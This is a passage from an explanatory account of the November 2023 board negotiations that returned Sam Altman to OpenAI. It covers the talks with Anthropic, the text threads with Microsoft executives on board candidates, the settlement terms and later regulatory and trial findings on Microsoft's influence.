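Microsoft was a defendant in the case, so Nadella had a reason to describe the offer as defensive rather than as an attempt to take over OpenAI. But his account fits what he said at the time, since he kept supporting Altman's return after announcing the hire. It also fits the message Altman sent staff on his return, later published by OpenAI, in which he thanked Microsoft's leaders for being ready to welcome everyone if "our primary goal" had failed.

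## The negotiations and the agreement on a new board

Altman and the directors were discussing his return the morning after they dismissed him. Only the sitting directors could appoint new ones, so even directors who were willing to resign had to agree on their successors first. Altman could threaten to take the staff to Microsoft, but he could not appoint directors himself, so much of the bargaining was about who would serve on the new board.

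### The missed deadline and the approach to Anthropic

On Saturday, November 18, The Verge reported that the directors had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had missed the deadline for doing so. Altman was reportedly unsure about returning and wanted major changes, including a new board. These reports relied on unnamed sources, but a text Altman later sent Murati gives them some support. He asked her why the board had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back."

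The directors also considered an option that did not involve Altman's return, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025. Sutskever testified that on Saturday, or possibly Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for OpenAI to merge with its competitor Anthropic, whose leaders would take charge. He did not know which company had approached the other first. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela. Anthropic's leaders were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

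Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He recalled that the other directors were "a lot more supportive," Toner most of all, though he could not say for certain that anyone had argued for it. This is one person's memory, two years later, of an idea he disliked. He was also answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, who had an interest in showing that the directors had favored a competitor.

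### Sunday's talks and Shear's appointment

On Sunday, Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Nadella as mediator. Nadella was not neutral, since Microsoft had spent Saturday preparing a subsidiary for Altman. According to Bloomberg, Altman's return depended on the directors clearing him of wrongdoing. The possible new directors included Taylor, Chesky and the businesswoman Laurene Powell Jobs. Microsoft reportedly also sought a board seat.

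D'Angelo was looking for a compromise. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) draws on 78 texts from the trial exhibits that Altman and Murati exchanged over about 14 hours. In them, Altman wrote that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration," but that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it would not work and that they had to prepare for "plan b," presumably the Microsoft subsidiary.

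Altman later asked Murati whether things were going well or badly. "Directionally very bad," she replied. The directors had taken her through their reasons and were convinced that he could not be chief executive. Altman offered to "just walk away if that helps," but worried that the board was preparing "crazy lawsuits" against him. Murati told him the directors wanted a new chief executive that night, and identified Shear as "rando twitch guy." She hoped Nadella could "help undo this." Field dates this exchange to about 2:30 on Monday morning, which is probably not Pacific time, because Nadella had announced Altman's hiring before midnight.

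Before appointing Shear, the directors had reportedly offered the job to Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub, and Alex Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, but both turned it down. When the directors appointed Shear, they told staff that they stood by Altman's dismissal as "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They wrote that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. Murati texted Nadella something close to "not putting my name on this."

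The staff letter objected to Murati's replacement, but Toner testified that Murati had not wanted to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner found her "remarkably passive" after the dismissal, but Murati did act on Altman's behalf by rehiring him. She told Altman that D'Angelo knew she had done so, which gave the directors good reason to doubt that she would carry out their decision.

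### Why the directors settled

The texts also show that Altman knew about the staff letter before the board received it. He asked Murati whether it was time to send it. She replied that it "wouldn't matter," because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and did not want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). Early on Monday, November 20, she was more hopeful, texting Scott that they were "close to having the board resign." When he asked whether it was "for real this time," she answered that Sutskever had signed "our petition."

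Sutskever's signature affected the balance of votes on the board as well as morale. The three independent directors could still outvote him, but the board would be deadlocked if one of them also changed sides. D'Angelo was the most likely to do so because he had been working on a compromise since at least Sunday.

The directors were also under personal pressure. According to Fortune (2023), Toner later said a lawyer had told her that the dismissal might bring the company down and that she would breach her fiduciary duties if she did not resign immediately. The lawyer's argument was weaker than it sounded, because Toner's duty was to the charity and its mission. But she could not dismiss the risk, because the charity depended on the company for nearly everything it did.

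Sutskever testified that Toner made the remark the staff letter complained about, telling the executives that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission. She was responding to their warning that the company would not survive without Altman, and Sutskever thought she had put it "even more directly than that." He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that the answer at that point was "definitely" no.

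The board was unprepared for the opposition to Altman's dismissal. Sutskever called the process before it "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters." He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way. The board's evidence was also awkward to use because most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he had not checked her accounts with the other people involved. By Monday she was leading the effort to bring Altman back. Toner complained that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to their decision. The board may have never given staff the written evidence they kept requesting partly because publishing it would have exposed her role.

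Appointing Shear did not relieve the pressure on the directors. He had promised an investigation into Altman's dismissal, and by Tuesday he was discussing a settlement with them. He left after about 72 hours and said he was "deeply pleased" with the result.

None of the three independent directors has fully explained in public why they settled. Musk's lawyer asked Sutskever why they did, but the released pages of his deposition do not include an answer. The directors most likely settled because they had run out of alternatives. The Anthropic talks had failed, the staff would not work for Shear, and the directors could still use their votes to get something in return for leaving.

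### The text thread of November 21

On Tuesday morning, Altman texted Nadella and Scott that he had "a positive update, ish." The thread that followed became an exhibit in Musk v. Altman. An early public version hid most of the names, but a later one, which GeekWire described during the trial, restored many of them. Published accounts disagree on the times of the messages, but the order of the main ones is reasonably clear.

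Altman first described the prospects for a five-member board as "reasonably positive." Nadella asked whether the plan was still Larry Summers (an economist and former US Treasury secretary), one other person and "you three," which suggests that Altman may still have expected a seat. Altman replied that Summers was confirmed but the other places were "still up in air."

Altman then asked whether a particular candidate, apparently Diane Greene, the former chief executive of Google Cloud, would be acceptable. Nadella said no, and Scott's response to Greene was a "strong strong no." Scott suggested Bing Gordon, a veteran video game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella pointed out his connections to Amazon, where Gordon had been a director for 14 years. Nadella testified that he objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors, GeekWire reported.

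Microsoft's executives also suggested candidates for the board. Nadella proposed Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former chief executive of the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, a former chief executive of Xerox. Smith, whom Nadella had added to the thread, recommended Anne Sweeney, a former Disney television executive, and Leslie Kilgore, a former marketing chief at Netflix. Scott offered a longer list that included Jeff Weiner, the former chief executive of LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. He also called Belinda Johnson, a former chief operating officer of Airbnb, "great." Scott joked that he could quit Microsoft for six months and take a seat himself, and Nadella gave the message a thumbs down.

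Musk's lawyer later asked Nadella why none of the directors he suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella said he did not think safety had been the problem. He wanted a board with enough "maturity to make sure that OpenAI doesn't blow up." This was a reasonable concern for an investor. In January 2023, Smith had sent Microsoft's board a memo projecting a $92 billion return on its investment in OpenAI. But the charity's directors were responsible for more than keeping the company stable.

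Altman eventually proposed a smaller board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo. He would be chief executive but not a director, and Taylor would handle the inquiry into his dismissal. Smith disliked the idea and warned Altman that "your future would be decided by Larry," whom he considered smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. Altman said he would accept Summers after their conversations. He wrote, "it's bullshit but i want to save this," and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number.

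### The terms

OpenAI announced an "agreement in principle" at 10:03 p.m. Pacific time, in a post that Mollman (2023) quoted. Both sides had given ground.

| Term | Who conceded it | What happened afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Altman returns as chief executive | The directors | The change took effect on November 29, 2023 |
| Toner, McCauley and Sutskever leave the board | The directors | None of them was a director in May 2026 |
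| Altman and Brockman stay off the board | Altman and Brockman | Altman rejoined in March 2024 |
| A formal inquiry into the dismissal | Altman | It ended in March 2024 |
| D'Angelo stays | Altman, who had wanted all the directors responsible to resign | He was still a director in May 2026 |
| Summers joins | Altman, reluctantly | He resigned in November 2025 |
| Taylor becomes chair | Neither side, as far as is known | He was still chair in May 2026 |

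The staff accepted less than their letter had demanded, since D'Angelo stayed on the board. Altman got his job back, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The directors secured two checks on Altman, the inquiry and his exclusion from the board, but both ended within about four months.

Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct the inquiry. In March 2024, the firm concluded that Altman's behavior "did not mandate removal." That leaves open whether the directors were wrong to dismiss him, because a board can be entitled to remove a chief executive without being obliged to. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that WilmerHale had produced no written report, although many employees and executives had expected one. Outsiders therefore have little way to check the firm's conclusion. Altman recalled that the new directors received oral briefings on the details, but a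 person involved disputed this. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but that he was "too removed" to judge the investigation itself.

Altman rejoined the board that month, along with three new independent directors: Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. By May 2026 the charity's board had eight members. They were Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Altman; Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. All but Kolter also sat on the for-profit's board, Courthouse News reported. Summers had left after the release of his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein.

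Microsoft's formal gain was small and temporary. On Monday, November 20, Nadella called for changes in how OpenAI was run because "surprises are bad," but did not make clear whether Microsoft wanted its own directors (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*). In December 2023, Microsoft received the right to appoint a board observer, who could attend meetings but not vote. It gave up that right in July 2024.

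### How much say Microsoft had

The day after the deal, Meyer (2023), in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*, expected Microsoft to gain much more influence over OpenAI's decisions. He also thought antitrust regulators would have nothing to investigate because Microsoft had not absorbed the staff, but the Competition and Markets Authority opened its investigation 16 days later.

Musk's lawyers argued that the text thread showed how much influence Microsoft had over the charity's board despite having no formal role in it. GeekWire called this influence "something closer to a shadow veto." Nadella testified that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views, and that the board could have ignored them. Musk's lawyer also confronted him with his remark to the journalist Kara Swisher that "we are below them, above them and around them." Nadella said he had been talking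 about the technology.

The outcome fits neither account perfectly. None of the people Microsoft's executives proposed got one of the three seats, and Summers got one over Smith's objection. Desmond-Hellmann joined four months later, but it is unclear how much Nadella's suggestion contributed. On the other hand, neither Greene nor Gordon became a director. Nadella was right that the directors were free to ignore him, but Altman, who was negotiating with them, had asked for Microsoft's consent at each stage and would probably have found it hard to proceed if Nadella had refused.

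The Competition and Markets Authority had access to more of the internal documents than the trial made public. It concluded that Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events." It found that Microsoft had minimal direct contact with the directors and dealt mainly with Altman and his colleagues, and it attributed the staff letter to OpenAI's employees and executives. It also found that Altman had consulted Microsoft about the new board only after the directors had agreed in principle to his return, and that Microsoft's role was "not decisive." The text after this last finding is redacted in the published decision, so readers cannot see what evidence supports it.

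The same officials thought that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's active support. Its contacts with the directors, though few, may also have been important. If Altman's text to Murati was accurate, Nadella intervened substantially in the talks on Sunday by joining Altman in rejecting D'Angelo's proposed board.

The authority concluded more broadly that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI but not de facto control. OpenAI had at first denied that Microsoft had even material influence. In September 2024 it gave officials a different account, describing Microsoft's position in relation to five "critical inputs," though the published decision omits the details. By then, OpenAI was considering a restructuring that gave it a reason to complain about Microsoft's leverage. The authority also assessed the partnership as it stood in March 2025, after Microsoft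 had relaxed its exclusivity over OpenAI's computing. Its conclusion on control therefore does not establish how much power Microsoft had in November 2023.

The verdict in Musk v. Altman did not decide whether Microsoft had improperly influenced the choice of directors, or whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Musk had also accused Microsoft of aiding the alleged breach of OpenAI's charitable trust, and his side sought as much as $150 billion. The jurors had seen the thread and heard Nadella explain it, but on May 18, 2026, they found that Musk had sued too late under the statute of limitations, and the judge accepted their finding. To revive his claims on appeal, Musk would first have to overturn that finding.
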